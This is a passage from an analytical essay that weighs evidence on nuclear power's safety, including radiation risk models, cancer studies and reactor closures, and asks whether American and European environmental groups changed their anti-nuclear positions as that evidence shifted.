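Most of the projected Chernobyl deaths depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at the smallest doses. Scientists measure dose in sieverts or in grays, which are equivalent for the gamma rays that matter most here. The average person worldwide receives about 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. International guidance puts the added risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert.

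Suppose an accident gives ten million people one millisievert each. The linear no-threshold model predicts 500 cancer deaths, but if small doses do no harm, there would be none. No study could detect 500 extra deaths, because about two million of those people will die of cancer anyway.

The main evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Among them, deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 millisieverts, below which chance variation hides any effect. Opponents of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and some think that low doses are harmless or even beneficial (hormesis). *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018) describes studies that found less cancer in places with high natural radiation, though such places are often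 at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. One report found few lung cancers around Misasa, a Japanese spa town with high levels of radioactive radon gas. Six years later, researchers compared residents with high and low radon levels at home and found no difference.

Nuclear workers are a better group to study, because they receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports the latest main results of INWORKS, which followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States for almost 35 years on average. The study recorded 28,089 deaths from solid cancers, and the rate of those deaths rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%).

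Almost nobody in the study received a whole gray. The average dose was about 21 milligrays, which at that rate raises the risk of dying from a solid cancer by about 1%, for example from 20% to 20.2%.

The result weakens the case that regulators exaggerate the danger. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that a dose spread over years does less harm than the same dose received in an instant, although many scientists had expected it to. Their estimate is higher than the 32% per gray in a comparable group of bomb survivors, though the two are statistically compatible. Among workers with less than 100 milligrays, the estimate was higher still, at 112% per gray. Below 20 milligrays it was 130%, but the confidence interval ran from minus 133% to 406%, so those data are consistent with harm, no effect or a benefit.

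The researchers had no records of who smoked, so they checked for the effect of smoking indirectly. Leaving out lung cancer lowered the estimate only to 46%. They also looked at chronic lung disease, which smoking causes and low radiation doses are not known to cause, and found little sign of a link with dose. Some other patterns are harder to explain. Workers hired before 1958 showed an increase of only 20% per gray, against 122% for those hired later, and poor early badges may account for part of the difference. A study of Soviet plutonium workers, who received much higher doses, also found a risk per gray three to four times lower than INWORKS did. INWORKS makes a threshold near 100 milligrays less plausible, but it does not show what happens at one or two.

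### The American dispute over radiation rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model. His order said that the model and the rule based on it, known as ALARA, "lack sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported. ALARA requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit.

In its response, published on 15 July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with fixed dose levels that trigger particular precautions. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the radiation standards since 1991. The NRC would keep the linear model, however, because it found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what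 a worker may legally receive in a year. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to adopt hormesis.

The NRC did not find the model wrong, although it had a strong incentive to do so because it is under orders from a president who wants to quadruple nuclear output. It considers the model uncertain at very low doses and says ALARA has led to costly precautions that bring little benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the change. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, it calls the model scientifically established and says there is no safe level of exposure. The data on doses below 20 milligrays don't support that much certainty.

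The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). The NRC's plan to do the same was still a proposal in late August, when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it.

### Cancer near nuclear plants

While the NRC was preparing its proposal, a new study seemed to challenge the safety of reactors that had never had an accident. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared cancer deaths in American counties from 2000 to 2018. It scored each county by adding up the inverse of its distance from every plant within 200 kilometres. A county 50 kilometres from one plant and 100 from another scores 1/50 plus 1/100, about the same as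 a county 33 kilometres from a single plant. Counties with higher scores had more cancer deaths, even after the study adjusted for factors such as income, smoking and access to health care. It attributed 115,586 cancer deaths to proximity, with an interval from about 57,000 to 173,000.

If radiation from the plants had caused those deaths, the usual ranking would be badly wrong. The deaths total about 6,100 a year, and American reactors produced nearly 800 terawatt-hours a year in that period, so the rate would be about 8 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly three times the rate for gas.

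There are good reasons to doubt it. Alwadi and colleagues measured distance and had no data on radiation doses, and they state that their findings cannot establish a cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of cancer mortality*, the environmental scientist Jim Smith says that doses from a working plant are far below those from natural sources and do not change significantly over tens of kilometres. Amy Berrington, a cancer epidemiologist, notes that people exposed to radiation when young usually face the higher risk, whereas this study found the strongest effects in older people. She also asks why the researchers did not separately analyse the cancers that radiation causes most readily, since the data should have been available.

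The same team's earlier study, *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts, USA* (December 2025), found that the added risk became negligible beyond about 25 kilometres. Most people within 200 kilometres of a plant live much farther away than that, so this result fits poorly with a large national toll. Some unmeasured difference between the counties, such as how urban they are, seems a likelier explanation than radiation.

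Earlier national studies in the United States, Britain and Canada found no consistent link between living near a nuclear plant and cancer, but a German study found that children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of one had 2.2 times the usual risk of leukaemia. The doses there were far too small to explain the increase under any accepted estimate of radiation risk, and nobody has found another cause. Few children live that close to a reactor and childhood leukaemia is rare, so even a real effect of this size would barely change nuclear power's death rate per terawatt-hour.

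### What happened when reactors closed

Comparisons per terawatt-hour are averages, but the effect of closing reactors depends on whether a country replaces them with wind, coal or nothing. Two groups of economists studied actual closures.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied Germany's closure of ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. The government closed them for political reasons after Fukushima, and the economics of the plants had not changed, so the effect of the closures is easier to separate from other causes. They used hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and plant output to train a model that predicted how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output.

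Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of Germany's nuclear closures at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Germany had lost around 50 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year, which implies roughly 22 deaths per terawatt-hour, close to the standard rate for coal. The agreement is reassuring, but the death toll is an estimate rather than a count, and the two rates are not independent because both rely on the same kind of air pollution research. When the study appeared in a journal in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still found that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the closures to look worthwhile.

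Japan's closures did harm differently, by making electricity more expensive. After Fukushima the country gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared changes in prices, electricity use and deaths across the country's 21 largest cities. They found that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28% of the population, so if the rest of Japan reacted in the same way, the national figure would be around 4,500, which is more than the accident and the evacuation killed together.

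The Japanese estimate depends on how sharply people cut their heating when prices rise, and a government could have prevented some of those deaths by subsidising winter bills. The estimate excludes deaths from the smoke of the replacement fuel. Both studies also concern reactors that already existed. The evidence against closing a working reactor while coal plants are still running is much stronger than the evidence against declining to build a new one.

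### When the evidence changed

The critics' case depends on dates, because nobody can fault a group for ignoring what no one yet knew.

In October 1975 the NRC published the final version of the accident study that the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club had attacked in draft. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors had run for only about a thousand reactor-years by then, far too few to test that estimate. In 1978 an independent panel found that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Lester Lave and Linnea Freeburg had already concluded in 1973 that coal did more damage to health than nuclear power, but research on air pollution was still limited.

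An anti-nuclear group that reviewed its position in 1990 would have found little reason to soften it. Three Mile Island had released very little radiation, but Chernobyl had happened in 1986, and some projections put its death toll in the tens of thousands. Doctors had not yet reported the wave of thyroid cancers in children that followed the accident. Also in 1990, a committee of the US National Academies raised its estimate of cancer risk per unit of radiation dose to three or four times the 1980 figure.

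The evidence on coal improved soon afterwards. In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities study found that adults in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26% higher than those in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A 1995 study of about half a million Americans supported this finding. Much of the case for nuclear power came from this research, although it did not study reactors.

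The data for both halves of the comparison were available by 2005, when the Chernobyl Forum had published its projection and reactors had run for about 12,000 reactor-years. Markandya and Wilkinson published their rates two years later in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. The figures had reached environmentalists by April 2011, when the environmental news site DeSmog published *Chart*, a ranking of energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, weeks after Fukushima.

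By 2015 the evidence for nuclear power's safety was stronger still. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen had estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, and UNSCEAR had published its first assessment of Fukushima. But the first large INWORKS results, also from 2015, supported the linear model, so the evidence had not refuted critics of nuclear power on the danger of small doses.

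Serious accidents had also been more common than the 1975 study implied. By 2015 reactors had run for more than 16,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in every 3,300 reactor-years, six times the predicted rate. Excluding Chernobyl, whose design was very different from the American ones the study covered, lowers the rate only to one in 4,000. Meltdowns were more frequent than people in the 1970s expected, although many of those people also overestimated how many deaths a meltdown would cause.

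### What the record cannot settle

The 20,000 reactor-years of experience to date are too few to rule out an accident much worse than Chernobyl. If such an accident killed 100,000 people and happened on average once every 50,000 reactor-years, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none would have happened yet. With some 440 reactors in operation, it would occur about once a century and add 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour to the long-run average. Nuclear power would still be safer than gas by the standard figures. That average might not satisfy someone who thinks that 100,000 deaths at once, and the loss of a region, are worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades.

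A single accident can greatly change an energy source's death rate. Canary Media's *Chart* attributes hydropower's high rate largely to the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao Dam, which killed more than 170,000 people. A rate calculated in 1974 would have been much lower. The Fukushima accident could have been worse. Wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, and two weeks into the accident the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave areas as far as 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo.

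Deaths per terawatt-hour also leave out nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. No one has used a weapon derived from a civilian programme, so the recorded toll is zero. If someone did and killed ten million people, that would add about 95 deaths for every terawatt-hour of nuclear power ever produced, nearly four times the rate for coal. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability, or how much of the blame would belong to power reactors. Brower thought this was the most important question, and nobody can answer it from a good accident record.

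Used reactor fuel has harmed very few people so far, because operators keep it under water or in steel and concrete casks. People worry more about the thousands of years ahead, when the companies and governments now in charge of it may no longer exist. Finland has built a deep repository for its used fuel, which suggests that the engineering is possible. Fifty years of safe storage is weak evidence about the next ten thousand years, but engineers can also reason from geology, and the fuel becomes less radioactive with time.

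War has become a more pressing concern since 2022, when Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. The plant has repeatedly lost the outside power that runs its cooling pumps and relied on diesel generators instead. In February 2025 a drone pierced the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Neither event had caused a major release of radiation by the end of 2025. Nearly all of the safety record comes from peacetime.

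The record also comes from plants under strict regulation, and in some countries under close watch by opponents. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, and it held in most of the radioactive material when the core melted. After 1979 American regulators required better training and control rooms, and operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. We cannot assume the death rate would have been the same without these precautions. The NRC now argues that some of its own rules brought costs and little else, so not every rule can be credited with saving lives. Death rates cannot show which rules were useful, because no country has run the same reactors with and without them.

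### How far the second premise holds

The second premise, that the evidence on safety shifted in favour of nuclear power, holds for comparisons with coal and gas. The evidence that nuclear power was safer was respectable in 1975 and strong by the mid-1990s. Brower had implied that coal was the safer choice when he asked the country to try it first, but after about 2005 an informed group had little excuse for thinking so. Nuclear power remains safer than coal under any credible estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, and the German closures give an idea of the harm that ignoring this can do.

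The premise is weaker as a claim about radiation itself. INWORKS and the NRC's own review give opponents good grounds to keep saying that small doses probably carry small risks. Where opponents erred, they treated a small risk as a large one or forgot that the alternative also killed people. The evidence doesn't show that nuclear power is clearly safer than wind or solar, so a group that wanted to replace both coal and reactors with wind and solar could consistently accept every figure here, provided the replacements could be built in time.

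The evidence largely meets one of the Sierra Club's four conditions from 1974, operating safety, at least for well-regulated plants in peacetime. Progress on waste is real but incomplete. A critic can therefore fairly ask why a group was still warning about reactor accidents in 2010 as it had in 1975, but can't assume that better accident figures should have ended its opposition.

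## Whether the groups changed their position

The Sierra Club opposed new reactors in 1974 and still opposes them, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the evidence on safety. Over those fifty years, wind and solar power became much cheaper and several reactor projects went billions of dollars over budget, so a group that followed the evidence carefully could have kept the same position for different reasons. A group could also switch to new arguments without admitting that its old ones had weakened.

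### What would count as failing to update

Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Has the group acknowledged that nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal and gas?
2. Have the group's stated reasons changed along with the evidence?
3. Does the group apply its new reasons evenly, to the energy sources it likes as well as to reactors?

A group can pass all three tests and still oppose nuclear power. Evenness is the hardest one to pass by changing only slogans. For example, objecting to reactors because they take too long to build gives a group no reason to close one that is already running.

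Silence about coal's death toll counts against a group mainly after about 2005. A group's public statements are imperfect evidence of what its staff believe, but they are what voters and regulators hear.

### The Sierra Club

After Three Mile Island, the Sierra Club hardened its position. In May 1979 its directors called for the gradual closure of working reactors, arguing that "the possibility of human failure dooms the nuclear fuel cycle to unacceptable risks". Engineers can make human failure less likely but can't rule it out, so this objection would still apply after almost any improvement in the accident record. In 1986 the directors also opposed developing fusion reactors for electricity, citing leaks of radioactive tritium, the difficulty of dismantling the plants and high costs. The club's current policy page, *Nuclear Power*, still includes both resolutions.

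In June 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Sierra Club was debating whether to stop pressing for early closures, and that its leaders saw existing reactors as a bridge to renewable power. The newspaper also listed the club among the groups negotiating a law to keep two unprofitable nuclear plants in Illinois open while expanding renewables, according to *Shuttering of Illinois Nuke Plants Cause Enviro Groups to Rethink Opposition* (Dawid, 2016). Michael Brune, the club's executive director, told its leaders that the report was a "gross mischaracterization" and that nuclear power, "much like coal, oil, and gas, is a bridge to nowhere". The club repeated the phrase in a letter to the newspaper, which Energy Bulletin carried, and said it had joined the Illinois coalition to promote renewables and efficiency, "not preserve nuclear reactors".

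Brune's comparison fails the test of acknowledging the evidence, because coal is far deadlier than nuclear power.

Three months later, however, in September 2016, the club's directors amended the 1974 resolution. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, was still quoting the club's objection to "unnecessary economic growth" that summer. The current policy doesn't contain the phrase, so the amendment probably removed it. The remaining conditions concern reactor safety, waste, the diversion of material to weapons and the quality of regulation. Dropping the condition about growth was an improvement.

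The club did consider what would replace a closed reactor. In July 2017 two of its programme leaders sent its chapters a memo, *Clarifying Sierra Club policy and protocols related to nuclear subsidies and bailouts* (Mann and Simons, 2017), which acknowledged that closing nuclear plants could expose communities to more pollution from coal and gas. A chapter that wanted to accept a deal extending a reactor's life had to submit a written case. The club's anti-coal and anti-nuclear teams would both comment on it, and the board or its delegates would decide, with refusal as the default. Even when the club made an exception, its staff had to say "early and often" that it opposed nuclear power.

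Its public material was less balanced. A Sierra Club fact sheet from April 2017 states that nuclear power has "a big carbon footprint" because mining, construction and waste storage use fossil fuels. It cites an average of published estimates in which nuclear power emits twice as much carbon as solar panels and six times as much as onshore wind, though it adds that nuclear power emits far less than coal and gas. The UN's climate panel had reviewed the research in 2014 and found that nuclear power emits less carbon than large solar plants and about as much as onshore wind. Its median estimates were 12 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power, 11 for onshore wind, 48 for large solar plants and 490 for gas.

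In 2021 the pro-nuclear group Generation Atomic urged the Sierra Club to reconsider its position in an open letter, signed by the climate scientist James Hansen among others. It reminded members that William Siri and Ansel Adams had once favoured reactors (American Nuclear Society's *Generation Atomic to Sierra Club* (2021)). But volunteers in the club's Nuclear Free Team worked with its Iowa chapter on a resolution to "ramp up" the opposition (Sierra Club's *Aftermath of the Fukushima Disaster*). The Council of Club Leaders passed it in September 2023 by 30 votes to 8, with 6 abstentions. The resolution calls nuclear power "too costly, dirty, and dangerous" and asks the club to replace existing reactors urgently with renewables and efficiency.

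The Sierra Club's Conservation Policy Committee then recommended that the directors readopt the policy, which they did on 18 May 2024. The committee's stated reason was that the problems of safety, waste and weapons "have not been addressed". That is wrong, even if one can argue that the problems have not been solved, because regulators rewrote the rules on emergency cooling and operator training, and plant owners moved much of their used fuel into dry casks. The committee also dismissed the safety claims for small modular reactors as unfounded.

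The club still goes to court over the risk of accidents. In July 2026 it lost a case alongside Beyond Nuclear, a group that works only on nuclear issues, in which they argued that the NRC should consider harsher weather from climate change when it renews reactor licences. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's use of one general analysis of severe accidents for renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

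### Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace

Friends of the Earth is a federation of national groups whose records differ. The branch for England, Wales and Northern Ireland made the most serious attempt to check its position, by commissioning the Tyndall Centre, a network of British climate researchers, to review the evidence on new reactors. The review, published in 2013, found that the safety risks of nuclear power were closer to those of renewables and much lower than those of coal and gas. The branch still opposed new reactors, but its campaigners now put more weight on cost and delay. In 2014 Craig Bennett, one of its directors, told the BBC that the biggest risk of nuclear power was that it took too long to build and cost too much.

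By October 2026, campaigners were again citing the hazards of nuclear power. After the Green Party of England and Wales voted to drop its blanket opposition to nuclear power, 39 campaigners and academics wrote an open letter calling it "too slow, too hazardous, and too costly". The signatories included Mike Childs, head of policy at Friends of the Earth, and Doug Parr, chief scientist at Greenpeace UK (nuclear-news, *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn*, 2026). The main hazard they cited was military attack, with examples from Ukraine and the Gulf, which is a fair use of new evidence. They also warned that slow construction would mean "much longer fossil fuel burn", which is an argument against ordering new reactors but for keeping old ones.

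Greenpeace has not applied that argument to old reactors. When Germany closed its last three in April 2023, Greenpeace activists celebrated at the Brandenburg Gate with a model of a dead dinosaur. Coal still supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity that year. Greenpeace had also campaigned against coal, and in the same month it sued the European Commission for labelling both gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments. But it gave closing working reactors priority over closing coal plants sooner, even though the studies of Germany's earlier closures had already shown how many deaths this could cause.

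The federation's Japanese group helped publicize a joint statement by 100 organizations on 13 November 2026, during COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey. The statement urges governments to reject the goal of tripling nuclear capacity and to stop subsidizing reactors, according to Friends of the Earth Japan's *Nuclear Power Is Not a Climate Solution; Instead, It Is a Problem!* (2026). Its arguments are mainly about cost and long construction times.

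Campaigners quoted alongside it raised older concerns. Ayumi Fukakusa of Friends of the Earth Japan said that "even without an accident, the risks of radioactive waste and radiation exposure remain". That is true, but it leaves out how small the radiation doses from a normally operating plant are. Esther Yu, a South Korean campaigner, said that reactors due in the late 2030s could not help data centres that need power now. Her objection about speed also applies to South Korea's renewables so far, which she noted supply only about 10% of the country's electricity.

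### The Union of Concerned Scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists was early to treat existing reactors differently from new ones. In 2004 Alan Nogee, then head of its energy programme, said that the United States could not phase out nuclear power quickly without significantly increasing carbon emissions. In its 2009 plan for cutting emissions, the group assumed that the country's reactors would keep running past 2030.

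In November 2018 the group published *The Nuclear Power Dilemma*, which found that more than a third of American nuclear plants, with 22% of nuclear capacity, were unprofitable or due to close within a decade. If these and other marginal plants closed early, gas would supply most of the replacement power, and carbon emissions from electricity could rise by up to 6%. According to World Nuclear News' *Union of Concerned Scientists calls for policy to preserve nuclear*, the group proposed a national carbon price or a standard requiring a rising share of low-carbon electricity. A carbon price treats energy sources about as evenly as a policy can, because it charges each one for its emissions without favoring a technology.

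The press treated the report as a change of position. Axios' *Environmental group* (2018) described the organization as joining a growing number of environmental leaders who support existing plants for the sake of the climate. The group denied that it had "changed its position". Clemmer (2018), in *7 Things People Got Wrong with our Recent ‘Nuclear Power Dilemma’ Report*, pointed to its earlier statements and added that it "emphatically" did not think safety concerns were overblown. He listed several plants that it might make sense to close, including Indian Point, because it is close to New York, and Diablo Canyon, because of the nearby earthquake faults.

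Clemmer also set conditions for supporting a plant. The plant had to meet the highest standard in the NRC's inspection system, its owner had to open its financial records, and any subsidy had to be temporary. The group would withdraw its recommendation if the NRC weakened its standards. These conditions are far more specific than the Sierra Club's, because an outsider can look up whether a plant meets the NRC's standard.

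The last condition became important once President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said in June 2026 that "we no longer have confidence" in federal regulators to protect the public (ExchangeMonitor's *‘There is no nuclear renaissance going on,’ environmental groups say* (2026)). He was speaking mainly about new designs and did not call for operating plants to close. But under its 2018 conditions, the group would have to reconsider its support for operating plants if the NRC weakened the standards they must meet.

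In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, Lyman (2026) argues that the NRC is approving reactors without a conventional containment building, such as the four planned at the Dow site in Texas, before their developers have finished testing the fuel. The good average safety record of older plants does not address this concern, because those plants have containment buildings. Lyman also cites projections of tens of thousands of cancer cases from Chernobyl, which match the mainstream estimates based on the linear no-threshold model.

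### The Natural Resources Defense Council

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) has judged plants case by case, and its position shifted most in 2026. On 2 March it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it supported transferring the licence of Duane Arnold, a closed reactor in Iowa, to NextEra, the company that wants to restart it. Google has agreed to buy the plant's power for 25 years (NRDC's *Rising Demand, Real Choices*). NRDC's president, Manish Bapna, said the group had never before acted in support of an individual nuclear plant (Axios' *AI power demand cracks resistance to nuclear power*).

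The group's reasoning was even-handed. It said that coal and gas might otherwise power Google's data centre. Coal generation in Iowa rose by 32% between 2024 and 2025, although wind supplied nearly 60% of the state's electricity. The group called its support preliminary, asked for the safety measures that regulators required after Fukushima, and raised concerns about the NRC's independence.

NRDC changed its position less than its filing in support of restarting Iowa's Duane Arnold reactor suggests. In 2016 it had helped negotiate the Illinois deal that kept two plants open, and by 2023 it was lobbying against federal money for American production of reactor fuel. The Iowa filing still upset former allies. Beyond Nuclear's *NRDC lends its support to restart closed reactor* calls it a "disappointing reversal" and points out that Duane Arnold is nearly identical to the reactors that melted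 down at Fukushima. The restart was still under federal review in August, when NRC staff proposed to find that it would have no significant environmental impact, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues draft EA/FONSI for Duane Arnold restart*.

### Diablo Canyon after 2016

At Diablo Canyon, several of the groups had to choose between an existing plant and its likely replacements, and they chose to close the plant. In June 2016 PG&E agreed with Friends of the Earth, the NRDC, two other campaign groups and the plant's unions to close both reactors when their licences ran out, in 2024 and 2025. The company would withdraw its application to renew the licences and replace the power with efficiency, renewables and storage. The agreement allowed more than eight years to prepare, which was far more careful than Germany's response to Fukushima. State regulators approved the closure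 in January 2018 but did not order all the replacement power the parties had proposed. That September the legislature committed the state to replacing the power without carbon emissions.

The plan depended on the new supply arriving in time. Heatwaves strained the grid, and in 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom asked the legislature to keep the plant open until 2030. A law, SB 846, allowed this and offered PG&E a forgivable loan of $1.4 billion. Nearly every legislator voted for the law, against the united opposition of the state's environmental groups, according to *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* by Ted Nordhaus. He co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank that published the piece.

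Friends of the Earth sued PG&E in April 2023 to enforce the 2016 agreement. Nordhaus calls it preposterous to claim that a private contract could bind the state, but the suit was against the company, and a party that bargained for a promise would ordinarily want to enforce it. A San Francisco judge dismissed the case that August because it would have interfered with state regulators. Whatever its legal merits, the suit sought to close the plant after the state had concluded that it still needed the power.

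In April 2026 the NRC renewed Diablo Canyon's licences (Velie, *Newsom won’t extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*, 2026). Federal permission now runs to 2045, but the plant also needs the state's approval to operate after 2030. In August, Governor Newsom declined to pursue a further extension and left the decision to his successor. The US Energy Department awarded PG&E another $271 million the same month (Pacific Coast Business Times, *Diablo Canyon receives $271M from DOE to support extending operations*, 2026). On 3 December state regulators approved nearly $934 million to keep the plant running through 2027, which PG&E expects to raise the average electricity bill by about 1% (Paso Robles Daily News, *Regulators approve $934 million to keep Diablo Canyon running through 2027*, 2026).

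Opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant now argue about money as much as earthquakes. *Environmental Orgs Sound Alarm on Extending Diablo Canyon's Operations into 2045* (Yamamura, 2026) describes a briefing that Mothers for Peace and other groups held for legislative staff in August 2026. John Geesman, a lawyer and former member of the state's energy commission, said that PG&E expected the plant to lose $595 million in 2027. The plant produces about 18 terawatt-hours a year, so the loss is about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Geesman calculated that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide by running the plant costs $71, twice the price of a carbon credit.

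Geesman's figure is less damaging than he suggests. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $190, so $71 a ton would be a good price unless the state could buy the same reduction for less. The price of a carbon credit depends on how many credits the state issues, and reflects only the cost of companies' cheapest cuts. The speakers' better argument was that the plant sometimes takes up transmission lines that wind and solar farms could use. California had more than 15 gigawatts of battery storage by 2025, up from less than one in 2019, so closing the plant around 2030 would be less risky than closing it on the original schedule.

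### From radiation to cost and speed

The argument that nuclear power costs too much dates back to at least 1976, when Amory Lovins, then the British representative of Friends of the Earth, made it in *Foreign Affairs*. But wind and solar, the alternatives the groups preferred, remained expensive for decades. In 2009 the investment bank Lazard put the average cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant at $123 per megawatt-hour, against $135 for onshore wind and $359 for solar. Wind became cheaper than nuclear power by 2011, and solar by about 2013. The lower cost of wind and solar therefore can't explain why a group opposed new reactors in 1990, though it could justify opposing them in 2015.

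The comparison now strongly favours the groups. These are Lazard's estimates from June 2025 for new American plants without subsidies:

| Source | Dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 37–86 |
| Solar | 38–78 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 48–109 |
| Solar with storage | 50–131 |
| Coal | 71–173 |
| Nuclear | 141–220 |

The nuclear figures are based largely on Vogtle 3 and 4, each of which took a little over ten years to build. Romm, a former Energy Department official and a critic of nuclear power, cites a total cost of $35 billion, or nearly $16 million per megawatt. He also quotes an estimate that new reactors would have little role in the United States if they cost much more than $6.2 million per megawatt. Construction of Hinkley Point C in England began in 2018, and the plant is not due to produce power until around 2030, while a solar farm usually takes a year or two to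 build.

A group could conclude from these figures that public money should go to wind, solar and batteries first, without exaggerating the danger of radiation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also expects the fate of planned American reactors to depend largely on whether they can compete with gas and renewables and on how much demand for electricity grows.

The groups seldom mention the limits of this argument. Lazard's figures for solar with storage are based on batteries that can supply power for a few hours, which isn't enough to power a grid through a dark and windless week. In 2018 Nestor Sepulveda, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues modelled power systems with no carbon emissions. They found that including sources that run on demand, such as nuclear power or gas plants that capture their carbon, lowered the cost by 10% to 62%.

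The time a power project takes also varies by country. Chinese companies often finish a reactor in five to seven years, and American wind and solar projects have recently waited about five years between applying for a grid connection and starting up. Cost and construction time are also weak arguments against a reactor that is already built, unless it needs large repairs or subsidies.

Nordhaus argues that critics can object to the cost of reactors only because they "stand upon the shoulders of the 1970s-era anti-nuclear movement", which raised that cost by frightening the public about radiation. He also accuses them of double standards for crediting public policy with making solar panels cheap while denying that regulation made reactors expensive, and for faulting nuclear power for failing to compete in markets while asking for heavy subsidies for renewables.

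Lyman concedes that some safety rules are expensive, though how much regulation added to the cost of reactors is a separate historical question. He cites a 2020 MIT study that found the containment building was one of the largest contributors to the cost of ordinary reactors, and says developers want to leave it out to save money. He thinks the protection is worth the cost. His position is consistent as long as he doesn't also treat that cost as unavoidable. A group that defends every existing rule while calling nuclear power hopelessly expensive should explain which rules are worth their cost.

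The groups can partly defend their position on subsidies. The Sierra Club argued in a 2017 fact sheet that subsidies are for new technologies and shouldn't prop up old ones. This fits the early support for solar power, which did become cheap, and counts against paying to keep old reactors open. But the same principle would also allow subsidies for a first small modular reactor and deny them to a mature wind industry.

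Even if Nordhaus is right that opponents made reactors expensive, a utility that orders one today has to pay today's price, so his charge doesn't settle what anyone should build now. It does bear on whether the groups would welcome a cheaper reactor. The Sierra Club's policy gives little reason to expect that, because cost is not among the conditions for ending its opposition.

### How far the third premise holds

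The premise that the groups did not change their position when the evidence did is true of some and false of others.

| Group | Safety evidence acknowledged | Reasons changed | Reasons applied evenly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Partly | Yes, by 2004 | Mostly | Largely updated |
| NRDC | Indirectly | Yes | Yes in Illinois and Iowa | Updated late, plant by plant |
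| Friends of the Earth, England, Wales and Northern Ireland | It commissioned a review | Yes, though hazards returned in 2026 | Partly | Partly updated |
| Friends of the Earth, United States | Little sign | Cost added | No, at Diablo Canyon | Mostly not |
| Greenpeace | Little sign | Cost and speed added | Opposes gas and coal too, but welcomed the German closures | Mostly not |
| Sierra Club | Internally, in 2017 | Growth dropped, cost added | Rarely | Mostly not |

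Mothers for Peace does not fit the table because its main objection concerns earthquakes at one site, and a low worldwide death rate is little evidence about the risk there.

The groups that did change their position gave carbon emissions as their main reason, rather than the evidence on deaths. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepted existing reactors while insisting that its safety concerns were sound, and the NRDC took a similar position in Iowa. Some groups changed what they were willing to accept, but it is hard to say that any changed its mind about safety.

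The critics' case is strongest on working reactors. The Sierra Club, Greenpeace and the American branch of Friends of the Earth all supported closing them long after it was clear that coal and gas were much deadlier than nuclear power.

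## Fundraising as an explanation

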